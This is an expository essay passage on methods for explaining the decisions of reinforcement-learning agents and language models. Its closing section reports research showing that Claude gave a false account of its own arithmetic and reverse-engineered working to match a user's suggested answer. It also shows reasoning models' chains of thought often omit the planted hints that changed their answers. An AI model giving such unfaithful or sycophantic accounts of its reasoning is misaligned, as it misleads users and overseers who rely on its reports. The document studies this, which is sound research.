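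Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing credit that meets a few reasonable conditions, such as that the credits add up to the whole change and that a feature that never makes a difference gets none. But the proof takes the probabilities in the table as given, and someone must decide what the agent would do if it could not see a feature. The two cars behave identically when they see the whole sign, but their explanations differ only because of what Beechey and colleagues assume about partial information.

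A real policy needs its whole input, so the researchers estimate its behaviour under partial information by averaging what it does across all the situations the agent normally meets that share the known features. This can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. Suppose that the delivery robot turns left if and only if the right corridor is crowded, that half of the right corridors it meets are crowded, and that all the crowded ones and no others have yellow floors. Knowing that the floor is yellow is then enough to predict that the robot will turn left. The averages are therefore the same as for car B, and the floor gets a credit of 0.25, as much as the crowd.

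Another method fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. It gives the crowd 0.5 and the floor 0, which is correct for this network. But the calculation relies on the robot's response to crowds on grey floors, a combination it has never met, and it might behave strangely there. Neither method is reliable for every policy when features always occur together.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since even 20 features have more than a million combinations. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem.

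### What the features leave out

Even if an engineer solves all these problems and learns that the robot went left because of the person in the right corridor, she still doesn't know whether training taught it to expect a collision there, a delay, or something else. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), Baier, Keane and colleagues criticize feature attribution in general because it may reveal which features influenced an action, but not how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

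Beechey and colleagues give a partial answer by distinguishing between the agent's behaviour, its outcomes, and predictions of those outcomes. If the left and right roads are equally long, the direction on the sign affects which way the car turns but not how far it travels. The distance doesn't affect car A's turn, but an observer can use it to predict how long the journey will take. One can compute Shapley values for behaviour, outcomes and predictions. The values for outcomes measure how much each feature contributes to the total reward the agent will collect, but they don't show how the action leads to that reward.

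Other methods describe the expected future. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the predicted reward into the amounts expected at each time step, so an engineer might see that the robot's predicted reward of 7 consists of small losses over the next six steps and a large gain on the seventh. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, 2025) also explains an action by what is likely to happen after it.

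These forecasts add what Baier and colleagues found missing, but they can be accurate without being part of how the agent chose. If an engineer trains a forecaster on the behaviour of a finished robot, she learns where the robot's turns lead, but not whether the robot represented those outcomes before it turned. She could investigate that with probes and interventions of the kind used on the Sokoban network.

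### Splitting the Q-value

Designers usually build a reward out of several parts and then add them together before the agent receives it. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used it to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward, and it acts on their sum:

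Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … with one term for each type of reward

Suppose the delivery robot had received separate rewards for delivering the medicine, for the time it took, and for collisions. Its values of 7 and 6 might then break down as follows.

| | Delivery | Time | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 11 | −3 | −1 | 7 |
| Right | 11 | −1 | −4 | 6 |
| Left minus right | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

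The bottom row is called a reward difference explanation. The robot expects to deliver the medicine either way. The left corridor loses 2 units because it is slower but gains 3 because its collision risk is lower, so it scores 1 unit higher overall. The total alone would be equally consistent with the left corridor being faster and more dangerous.

The full list is tedious to read when there are many types of reward, as in the computer game Dota 2, which has more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation. It contains the smallest set of advantages that together exceed the sum of the chosen action's disadvantages. At the robot's junction the disadvantages come to 2, so the collision advantage of 3 is enough. The explanation also includes the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary. Here that is time, because without the time disadvantage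 the robot would need no particular reason to prefer left. The resulting explanation is "less risk of collision, although it takes longer", which leaves out delivery.

At another junction the robot might have advantages of 3 for collision risk, 2 for battery use and 1 for noise, and a disadvantage of 4 for time. Collision risk alone is no longer enough, because 3 is less than 4. Adding battery use brings the total to 5, so the explanation includes both and leaves out noise.

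The designers have to choose these parts before training begins, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. Since the update rule for an ordinary Q-value merges all the rewards into one number, each part needs its own running estimate from the start. All the parts also have to assume the same future actions. In the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend, the agent first finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total value, then moves every part towards

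reward of that type + γ × that part's value for a⁺ in the next situation

An earlier method calculated each part as if the next action would be the best one for that part alone. Suppose the left corridor leads to a second junction, with a fast, crowded way and a slow, empty one. The time part would be based on the fast way and the collision part on the slow way, so the robot's estimate would include the benefits of both. In a small grid world with gold, treasure and cliffs, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an agent trained with this method stopped directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until the game ended. Its gold part still included gold to be collected elsewhere, which stepping onto the treasure would have ruled out.

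In *xSRL* (2025), Shefin, Rahman and colleagues train two separate networks after a policy is finished, one to estimate its future task reward and the other to estimate its risk of breaking a safety constraint, without examining the policy's internals. These estimates can be accurate, but they only predict the policy's results from outside. The robot trained with separate rewards chose left because of a sum that contained the −1 and the −4, whereas a robot trained on a single total did not use any such numbers, even if somebody can calculate them later.

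Decomposition can expose problems that engineers would otherwise miss. Juozapaitis and colleagues applied it to an agent that lands a rocket on the Moon. Its designers had added "shaping" rewards, small bonuses and penalties that guide training, for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. These rewards determined almost all of the agent's choices, even close to the ground, where one would expect the crash penalty to dominate. In agents trained with the earlier method, the researchers also found that some parts of the value estimate were large and positive although the corresponding rewards could only be negative. They traced this to errors that the training algorithm had amplified. A faithful explanation can therefore include a mistaken estimate, if the agent acted on it.

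The method's main weakness is that it can divide a value only into the categories the designers chose. The robot's −4 for collision risk is still a total with several possible causes, like the 6. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tries to connect the parts to the scene by making a separate saliency map for each, but this brings back the difficulties that Atrey and colleagues found. And if the designers gave no separate reward for leaving patients undisturbed, that consideration cannot appear in the table, even if the robot has learned to keep away from wards because people there tend to get in its way.

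### Imitating the network with a decision tree

Instead of analysing the network, an engineer can train a simpler policy to imitate it. A common choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, such as "Is there a person on the right? If so, go left." The best-known method is VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018. It works as follows:

1. Let the trained network act, and record each situation with the action it chose.
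2. Train a tree to predict these actions, and give more weight to situations where a wrong choice would be costly.
3. Let the tree act, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the rest, train a new tree, and repeat. Keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 2 is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. At the robot's junction, the weight is 7 − 6 = 1. At the top of a staircase, where going forward has a value of −50 and turning back a value of 7, the weight is 7 − (−50) = 57, so the tree learns about stairs first. Step 3 is needed because an imperfect tree will make mistakes and end up in places the network never visits, where the tree would otherwise have no examples.

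Researchers judge such an imitation, called a surrogate, by its fidelity:

fidelity = number of situations in which the surrogate picks the network's action ÷ number of situations tested

Fidelity can be quite low. Shefin and colleagues summarise a policy as a graph, with similar situations grouped into nodes and actions drawn as arrows between them. For an agent that steers towards a goal past obstacles, the graph predicted 63.4 per cent of the actions. This fell to 42.8 per cent when an attacker interfered with the agent, and to between 31 and 35 per cent for three agents with added protection against such attacks. A summary that gets about two actions in three wrong may still show roughly what route the agent takes, but it can hardly explain a particular turn.

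An explanation can have high fidelity and still give the wrong reason for an action. If crowded corridors always have yellow floors, a tree that checks only the floor colour will match a robot that reacts only to crowds, with a fidelity of 100 per cent. The tree will stop predicting the robot's actions perfectly if the hospital changes its flooring. An engineer could catch the error by testing both policies on edited images that show a crowd on a grey floor, so fidelity depends heavily on the situations someone chooses to test.

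A surrogate that matched the network on every possible image could still reach its answers differently. In principle, an enormous list pairing each chess position with a move could match Leela's network every time. The list would contain no look-ahead, so nobody could learn from it that Leela represents the checkmate before giving up a knight.

The hospital could avoid the problem by running the tree in place of the network. Bastani and colleagues intended this use, because a tree is easier to check mathematically than a network. The question "Is there a person on the right?" would then be the rule the robot actually follows, as RULE037 was for MYCIN. But the tree would explain only the new robot's actions, not why the old one turned left. The hospital would also need a reliable way to detect people in camera images, and the detector would probably still be a neural network.

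### "Why left rather than right?"

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. "Why did the robot go left rather than right?" and "Why did it go left rather than wait?" need different answers, because a crowd in the right corridor could explain why the robot didn't go right but not why it moved at all. Explanations that answer such questions are called contrastive. The reward difference explanation is contrastive because it compares two actions.

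A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the situation that would have led to the other action. The engineer makes small, realistic changes to the scene, runs the policy on each changed scene, and looks for the smallest change that makes Q(right) exceed Q(left). Either removing the crowd or putting a second crowd in the left corridor might be enough, and nothing in the policy determines which of these is the explanation.

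Like blurring one patch at a time, the method can also miss two causes when either one alone is enough to produce the action. Suppose the right corridor contains both a crowd and a trolley. Removing either one raises Q(right) only from 6 to 6.5, still below 7, but removing both raises it to 8. An engineer who tests one object at a time would see no change in the robot's turn, whereas Shapley values would credit both objects.

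Some researchers use causal models, which are diagrams with arrows showing what affects what. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs* describes an earlier system that used a handmade causal model to explain why an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II did or did not take an action. In such a model, barracks might let the player train soldiers, and soldiers might help win battles. The system would answer "Why did you build barracks?" by following the arrows from the barracks to victory. It would answer "Why not build something else?" by comparing this chain with the one for the alternative.

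But people drew this diagram from their own knowledge of the game. A model-free agent might have learned that building barracks tends to lead to high reward in certain situations without representing soldiers. The chain from barracks to victory can be true, and so give a normative reason for the action, while playing no part in why the agent chose it. The same worry applies when a program learns the diagram from records of play, because those records show what the actions led to, not what the agent computed.

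*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains the manoeuvres of simulated cars by rerunning the traffic simulation with something changed. A language model chooses the changes and puts the results into words. In one example, a user asks why a car moved into the left lane. When the system removes a second car that had cut in ahead, the first car stays in its lane. When the system keeps the second car but forces the first to stay in its lane, the journey becomes less safe and less efficient.

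These two simulations support different conclusions. The first changes the surroundings and leaves the car free to choose, so it is evidence that the second car caused the lane change. The second simulation overrides the car's choice and shows what the lane change achieved. That may justify the manoeuvre, but the car could have changed lanes for a different reason and ended up safer by luck. The explanation that the car moved over "because it was safer" therefore needs both kinds of evidence.

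Gyevnár and colleagues tested their system in ten traffic scenarios with five language models. Compared with simpler methods, it raised the perceived correctness of the explanations by at least 7.7 per cent for every model. For four of the models, predictions of where a car was heading also improved by 23 per cent. Another language model judged the results, so they don't establish that people would benefit. The approach also requires a simulator that reproduces how everyone else on the road would react, and a hospital is unlikely to have a similar simulator for its corridors.

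### Do explanations help people?

Researchers often evaluate explanation methods by asking people to rate the explanations. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated causal models of single decisions higher than a diagram of the agents' whole behaviour, with averages of 4.38 and 3.75 for whether the explanation contained enough information. Such ratings measure how plausible an explanation seems, so people might rate a clear diagram of the wrong cause just as highly.

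Testing whether people can use an explanation is more informative. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), each participant answered questions about what a team of agents would do, once with the paper's new explanations and once with those of an older method. The new explanations included how the agents' tasks depended on one another and which tasks might not happen. Participants answered more questions correctly with the new explanations and preferred them, although they were more complicated.

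Shefin and colleagues ran a larger study, with 270 participants in nine groups of 30. Everyone watched videos of an agent steering towards its goal, then answered questions about what it would do in a dangerous situation, why, and whether it would arrive safely. Some participants saw only the estimated reward and risk of the agent's actions, some saw the graph of its whole policy, and some saw the graph with the estimates added. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

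| | Unprotected agents under attack | Protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.1 | 68.9 |
| Graph only | 60.4 | 73.7 |
| Graph and estimates | 60.4 | 77.4 |

The graph clearly helped more than the estimates did. Adding the estimates to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agents and a difference of less than four points for the protected ones, so there is rather little support for the claim that the combination is best. For one of the protected agents, only 70 per cent of participants correctly identified the safer of two agents when they had both the graph and the estimates, compared with 83 per cent when they had the graph alone. The study also had no group that watched the videos without any explanation, so we can't tell how much participants learned from the videos themselves.

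Participants did best on the protected agents, whose graphs predicted only about a third of the actions. People can evidently answer general questions about an agent using a summary that is often wrong about its individual moves. Such a summary may be enough for a nurse who wants to know whether the robot will keep out of her way, but it would not let an investigator establish why the robot hit someone.

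Neither kind of study directly tests whether an explanation is faithful, because a wrong account of the cause can still yield good predictions, as the tree that checks for yellow floors does. The experiment with hint pixels came closer, since Greydanus and colleagues had planted the cause and knew what a correct explanation would contain. An engineer could similarly train the delivery robot in corridors where a small mark on the wall always indicates the quicker route. After using interventions to confirm that the robot relies on the mark, she could see which methods find it. A method that misses the mark has a serious problem, but the mark is visible, simple and in one place, so finding it is easier than finding a tendency to play safe that is spread across the last layers of a chess network.

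## Can a second model put a policy's reasons into words?

A nurse who sees a delivery robot turn left would probably rather hear a one-sentence explanation than study a saliency map or a decision tree. The robot's network outputs only actions, so researchers have trained or prompted a second model to write the explanation. This model usually receives a description of the situation and the action, and sometimes a long record of the robot's behaviour, but nothing from inside the robot's network.

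### Learning from people who play Frogger

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) introduced a way of explaining an agent's move as if a person had made it. They used the arcade game Frogger, in which the player moves a frog across a busy road and then over floating logs. They pointed out that people sometimes lack access to their own reasons and make up a plausible account when pressed, and that listeners still learn something from it. They also said that their method's sentences need not reflect how the agent decides.

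The method treats explanation as translation from game positions into English. In the first version, 12 people played while thinking aloud, which produced 225 explained moves. The researchers turned these into rules that could generate a suitable sentence for any move, and trained a network on the results. On moves held back from training, the network produced the right kind of sentence 69 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common kind would have been right 17 to 20 per cent of the time. A sentence counted as right if it matched the researchers' rule for that move, so the score doesn't measure whether the sentences were true of any agent.

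Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained a network directly on what people said:

1. Sixty people played a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after each move so that they could explain it aloud. Software transcribed their words, and the players corrected the text. This gave more than 2,000 explained moves.
2. The researchers wrote each position as a string of symbols, one for each object on the grid, and added the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives.
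3. A network of the kind used for machine translation learned to turn these strings into the players' explanations.

One version of the network, "focused-view", received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, and the other, "complete-view", received the whole board. The focused-view network's explanation for one step to the right was that there were cars to the left and in front, so the frog had to move right to avoid them. The complete-view network's explanation for the same step was that the frog moved to be nearer the centre, where it would have more time to react to cars from either side.

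### What the listeners rated

In the 2017 study, 53 people imagined they were trapped in a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots that moved identically. One explained its moves with the network's sentences, one only announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. Participants most often ranked the explaining robot first for satisfaction and the numerical robot last. One participant said the explaining robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

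In the first of the 2019 paper's two studies, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales: one from one of two networks, one from a player that three researchers had agreed was the best for that move, and one picked at random from the whole collection. Participants rated how much each rationale gave them confidence in the frog's ability, seemed human, justified the move, and helped them understand why the agent had made it. Both networks' rationales scored higher than the random ones on all four questions and lower than the best human ones. The researchers acknowledge that a random rationale is a low standard, since it may not fit the scene at all.

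In the second study, 65 people compared the two networks. The complete-view rationales gave 48 people more confidence in the agent, compared with 15 for the focused-view ones. More people also preferred the complete-view rationales for a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). One participant thought the detail would show which steps had led to the mistake, and hoped to "fix a problem within that reasoning".

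Human players made the moves in the 2019 videos, so the rationales didn't describe a trained policy. Applying the method to a trained policy wouldn't reveal its reasons either, because the network would still receive only the position and the move. Suppose one agent steps right because it detects a car, and another because it always steps right on that square. The network gets the same input in both cases, so it can't tell the agents apart.

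Ehsan and colleagues found that a simple Q-learning agent could play Frogger well when it saw only a limited window around the frog. If the complete-view network, whose explanations people preferred, explained that agent's moves, it could mention a truck that the agent had no way of detecting.

These rationales may still often be right. A car beside the frog is a normative reason to move, and a well-trained agent probably responds to many of the things that people mention. But the method doesn't show when what people mention is what the agent responds to. Outsiders in the studies that Nisbett and Wilson cited did something similar when they explained other people's behaviour from a description of the situation.

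### Summaries written from a log

Large language models can write explanations without first learning from thousands of human examples. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, a system that uses one to describe an agent's general strategy. A program first turns each observation and action into words, such as "The agent is facing a locked door". For most of the agents studied, the language model GPT-4 Turbo then received a description of the task and the log of 50 complete attempts at it. It wrote several summaries, and software chose one that was neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

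Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked SySLLM's summaries of eight agents. They watched two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries, which the researchers compared with SySLLM's claim by claim, counting partial matches as half. On average, SySLLM covered 84 per cent of the experts' claims, and the experts accepted 84 per cent of SySLLM's. All six experts rejected SySLLM's claim that one agent often checked for walls in its path and on neighbouring squares.

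These scores measure whether observers agree about what an agent does. One of the agents played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, by choosing every action at random. The paper prints six points from the summary of this agent, including a "poor survival strategy", a failure to learn from past mistakes, and "predictable behavior". None of the six mentions that the agent acts at random. The experts nevertheless accepted 93 per cent of the claims in the summary, the highest figure for any agent. Much of the summary was accurate, because the agent did survive badly, but it attributed a poor strategy to an agent that had none.

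In a separate study, 192 people compared SySLLM's summaries with videos of selected moments from an agent's behaviour. The text scored higher on all eight questions about quality, and 75.5 per cent preferred it. Each participant then tried to match either a text or a video summary to the right agent out of three. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For one agent, those who had read the text were significantly more confident in their answers.

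Some participants thought they had learned the agent's reasons. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier account of the same study, one participant said the text revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. The agent was a neural network trained by reward, and nobody had written any such code for it. The rule may describe the agent's movements well even if the network does not compute it.

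### Starting from a decision tree

From a log of what an agent did, a language model can only infer which features of the situation mattered. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) supply some of this information by training a decision tree to imitate the agent. For each action, they then give the language model the questions and answers that led the tree to that action, and ask it to explain the action.

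Researchers tested this in a simulated rescue, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They had written the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the correct explanations. Under the "Rescue" strategy, agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Under "Search", they explore every room first. Some moves fit both strategies. For example, an engineer who walks east past some rubble might be heading for other rubble or for an unexplored room.

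The researchers checked GPT-4's explanations of 20 such ambiguous moves by agents that were following Search. When GPT-4 received the tree's questions, it identified Search in 90 per cent of cases. The questions were mostly about whether rooms had been explored, so the model could infer that the agent was ignoring the rubble for now. GPT-4 never identified Search when it received a sample of the agent's past behaviour instead, or when it received no information about past behaviour. In both cases it tended to attribute the moves to Rescue.

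The language model had apparently been filling gaps by assuming the agent would act as a sensible rescuer would. This is a serious fault in an explainer, because people most need an explanation when an agent does something unexpected. The tree corrected the assumption about strategy, but GPT-4 still named the agent's specific goal correctly in only 35 per cent of the ambiguous Search cases.

The test also favoured the method because it used a hand-written policy, which a tree should be able to copy fairly easily. A neural network may respond to combinations of features that a small tree cannot express. If the tree tests for yellow floors when the policy reacts to crowds, the language model will give the wrong reason in fluent English. Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations are not guaranteed to describe the real decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful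 enough to be useful.

### Turning explanations into rules

A sentence such as "the robot goes left when the right corridor is busy" suggests that the robot will go left the next time that corridor is busy. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests such predictions by converting the sentences into rules that a computer can run.

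A user of one such system might ask a robot, "When will you go left?" A language model turns the question into a database query that retrieves the recorded situations in which the robot went left. The system replaces each number in the records with a level such as "low" or "high", groups similar situations together, and keeps the conditions that the common situations in each group share. A template then turns these conditions into text such as "crowding on the right is high AND battery is high". The researchers had tried three language models for this last step, but the models left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest.

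The same condition may appear in the explanations of two different actions. Suppose the robot met a busy right corridor 100 times, went left 90 times and waited 10 times. Under one weighting the researchers considered, the rule for going left would get a weight of 0.9 and the rule for waiting 0.1, so the rules would give left as the action. The researchers can count how often the rules reproduce the recorded actions, how many situations no rule covers, and how many conditions appear under more than one action. They can also let the rules control the agent and see how well it performs. Terra and colleagues report satisfactory performance on certain tasks.

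This procedure can show that an explanation is too vague to predict anything, which a reader might not notice. A set of rules that passes every check still only imitates the policy, and has the same limits as a decision tree. A set of rules that mentions the right features could also fail because its division into "low" and "high" is too coarse.

### Checking answers against exact facts

Explanations often include claims about the environment, such as "the right corridor leads to a dead end". In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) test whether language models get such claims right. Their test uses a model checker, a program that takes a complete mathematical description of an environment and calculates the exact probability of an outcome, such as reaching the goal, for every situation.

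The description must list all the situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of every result. The quantities that the model checker finds satisfy

Q(s, a) = sum over next situations s′ of [probability of s′ after action a × V(s′)]

V(s) = the highest Q(s, a) among the available actions

V is the best chance of reaching the goal from a given square, so it is 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the goal is out of reach. For example, a player on slippery ice who steps towards the goal from the next square might reach it with probability 0.8, slide into a hole with probability 0.1, and slide to a square where V is 0.7 with probability 0.1. The step is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.87. Values calculated this way, unlike a trained agent's Q-values, assume perfect play after the first action.

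The model checker's results provide the correct answers to ten types of question:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| One situation | What is the chance of reaching the goal from here? Does every successful route pass through here? |
| The actions available | Which is best? Which is worst? How do they all rank? |
| A group of situations | Does it contain a dead end? Does it contain a point that every successful route passes through? |
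| Two situations | Which is more promising? Which is safer? Which one does every successful route pass through? |

The program tests whether every successful route passes through a situation by making that situation impossible to leave and recalculating the chance of success from the start. If the chance falls to zero, no successful route avoids the situation.

Gross and Spieker also select questions that are likely to be hard. For questions about the best action, difficulty is 1 minus the share of available actions that are optimal. If one of four actions is optimal, the difficulty is 0.75, and if two are optimal, it is 0.5. The program uses up to 20 of the cases with the highest difficulty for each type of question. This selection had only a modest effect. Of 220 comparisons with randomly chosen cases, the selected cases produced lower scores in 75, higher scores in 61 and the same scores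 in 84.

The researchers tested three language models in seven small environments. The table shows average scores in per cent for all seven and for two of them: the river-crossing puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and a scheduling task in which jobs take an unpredictable time and have a deadline.

| Source of answers | All seven | River puzzle | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step | 85 | 99 | 59 |
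| Gemma 4 31B | 70 | 69 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B, a very small model | 43 | 48 | 54 |
| Random answers | 51 | 64 | 53 |

Even the best model failed about 15 per cent of the tests, and in the scheduling task it did little better than random guessing. It scored 50 per cent when deciding whether groups of situations in that task contained a dead end, and half of the groups did contain one. It may have scored almost perfectly on the river puzzle partly because people have written about that puzzle so often, though the study didn't test this. An explainer that performs well on a famous problem may therefore do much worse on the problems of a particular hospital.

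The researchers' conclusion that the smallest model did worse than guessing on the selected questions is doubtful. In four of the environments, even random answers scored exactly 0 or 100 per cent on questions about which of two situations was more promising or which was safer. That would be very unlikely with 20 separate cases, so these scores probably depend on very few cases. Excluding these two types of question in those four environments raises the smallest model's average to about 50 per cent and lowers the random answers' average to about 47 per cent. The averages for the two larger models hardly change.

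### True about the corridor, false about the robot

In the experiments, the language models gave short answers in a fixed format about the environment and the best way to act in it, but had no policy to explain. Gross and Spieker argue that explanations consist of such claims, so a model that gets them wrong cannot provide the basis for faithful explanations of any policy. This seems too strong, because policies make mistakes too. If the robot goes left because builders had closed the corridor on the right during training, an explainer that wrongly describes that corridor as still blocked could come closer to the robot's reason than one that describes the layout correctly.

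An explanation can also mislead when its facts are correct. For example, it might attribute the robot's choice of the left corridor to the corridor's safety, which is real but which the robot's network never took into account.

The researchers note that a model checker could analyse a particular policy in the same way. It could show, for example, that a robot following the policy from the junction reaches the ward 92 per cent of the time. That would test claims about what the policy does and where its actions lead. But two policies that take the same action in every situation produce the same probabilities, even if one looks ahead and the other relies on a stored list of moves.

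### Liking, predicting and being right

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 29 people watched an agent in the rescue simulation and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times higher with explanations based on the tree than with those based on a log of behaviour, and 4 times higher than with no explanation. These ratios suggest that people predicted worse with log-based explanations than with none, although the paper does not report a test of that comparison.

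The same participants showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over the log-based ones. In interviews, some said that a log-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but that they still liked it as much or more, because it might have been true of a different agent. They preferred explanations by a human expert to the tree-based ones, though the two were about equally useful for prediction. When participants marked statements they thought were false, their marks were not significantly related to which statements were actually false. Choosing an explainer by asking users which one they like could therefore easily lead to choosing the one that misleads them most.

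Asking readers to predict a policy's actions is a better test of whether an explanation is useful, but a reader can predict correctly from a wrong reason. Factual checks catch falsehoods that readers miss, but only when someone knows whether the claim is true. Of these studies, the ones that used hand-written policies came closest to testing the reasons themselves, because the researchers knew which considerations each policy used.

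An engineer could extend this idea to trained policies by training each one to respond to a known cue, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels. If she trained one robot to avoid crowds and another to avoid yellow floors, their logs could be identical in a hospital where crowds and yellow floors always occur together. A language model that read only those logs would have no basis for giving different reasons for the two robots' actions.

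## Do language models state the reasons they act on?

A language model can describe its own actions, so nobody has to train a second model to do it. Before it books room B, the office agent may write that the room has enough seats for eight people, and it may give the same reason when someone asks about the booking later. Only the earlier statement could have influenced the booking, because it was in the model's context when the model chose the room. The later statement can still be true if the model can recover what led it to book the room, or if it guesses correctly.

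### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case in which a model, when asked afterwards, gives a wrong account of how it reached its answer. Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers looked for activation patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, then traced how these patterns affect one another as the model produces the answer.

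They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit. Suppose the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97. Since 6 + 9 = 15, the sum must end in 5, and 95 is the only such number in that range. This procedure never carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught at school, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own method for doing it. If so, nothing in its training required the explanation to match the calculation. People also tend to explain what they did by giving the usual account of how such things are done, as the shoppers with the stockings may have.

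The school method is a good justification of the answer, because anyone can follow it and confirm that the sum is 95. As an explanation of how Claude got the answer, it could mislead a teacher who wanted to correct Claude's mistakes, because she would look for forgotten carries when the fault might lie in the estimate.

This example covers one easy sum, and it concerns how Claude reached an answer, not why it acted. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that the tools may introduce artefacts. The researchers found no sign of a carrying step, but they could have missed one.

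### Working backwards from the user's answer

The steps that a model writes before its answer can also be misleading. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude cannot calculate such a cosine unaided, but it gave a value of 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The tracing indicated that Claude had obtained the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's steps changed to reach the new answer.

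Claude did not do this when the problem required the square root of 0.64. It actually computed the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user had suggested.

Both texts look like ordinary working, and a reader could not tell from the layout or tone which to trust. Anthropic reports that understanding one of these traces takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Researchers who want to examine thousands of answers therefore use a less laborious experiment.

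### Planting a hint

The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question, and record its answer and its chain of thought.
2. Pick one of the wrong options, say C, and ask the question again with a hint that points to it. The prompt might state that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model chose another option the first time and C the second time.
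4. Check whether the second chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Adding the hint is a causal intervention on the input, like editing a person out of the delivery robot's camera image. The experimenter gets evidence about what changed the answer and can compare it with what the model wrote.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long passage of thinking before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

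Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. One of the six hints only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. The other five, which added text to the prompt, changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought had relied on the hint. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases, from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

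DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints in this study, almost twice the figure from 2025. Young thinks the likely causes are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the testing method, and neither measures how honest DeepSeek-R1 is in general.

Young also applied a second measure, which counted a chain of thought as acknowledging the hint if it contained a telltale phrase, such as a reference to what the professor said. A panel of three language models judged only the remaining cases. The table compares the two measures.

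| What the hint claimed | Cases | Acknowledged, single judge (%) | Acknowledged, phrases and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

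The two figures for the professor differ so much because a model can mention a consideration without presenting it as a reason. It might note that the professor favours C, work through the chemistry, and conclude that C is correct on chemical grounds. A reader would then think that the chemistry had decided the answer. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half of the cases the judge did not find that their reasoning relied on the professor's opinion.

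The low figure for the earlier conversation may be partly due to chance. A model that is about equally likely to give either of two answers can switch between them without any influence from the hint. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so we don't know how often this happened. Moving the wrong answer to the top of the list changed the answer in 186 of about 6,000 runs. If chance produced as many switches in the runs with the earlier-conversation hint, then in 186 of those 650 cases there would have been no influence to acknowledge. Leaving them out would raise the rate from 35.5 to about 50 per cent, still the lowest in the table.

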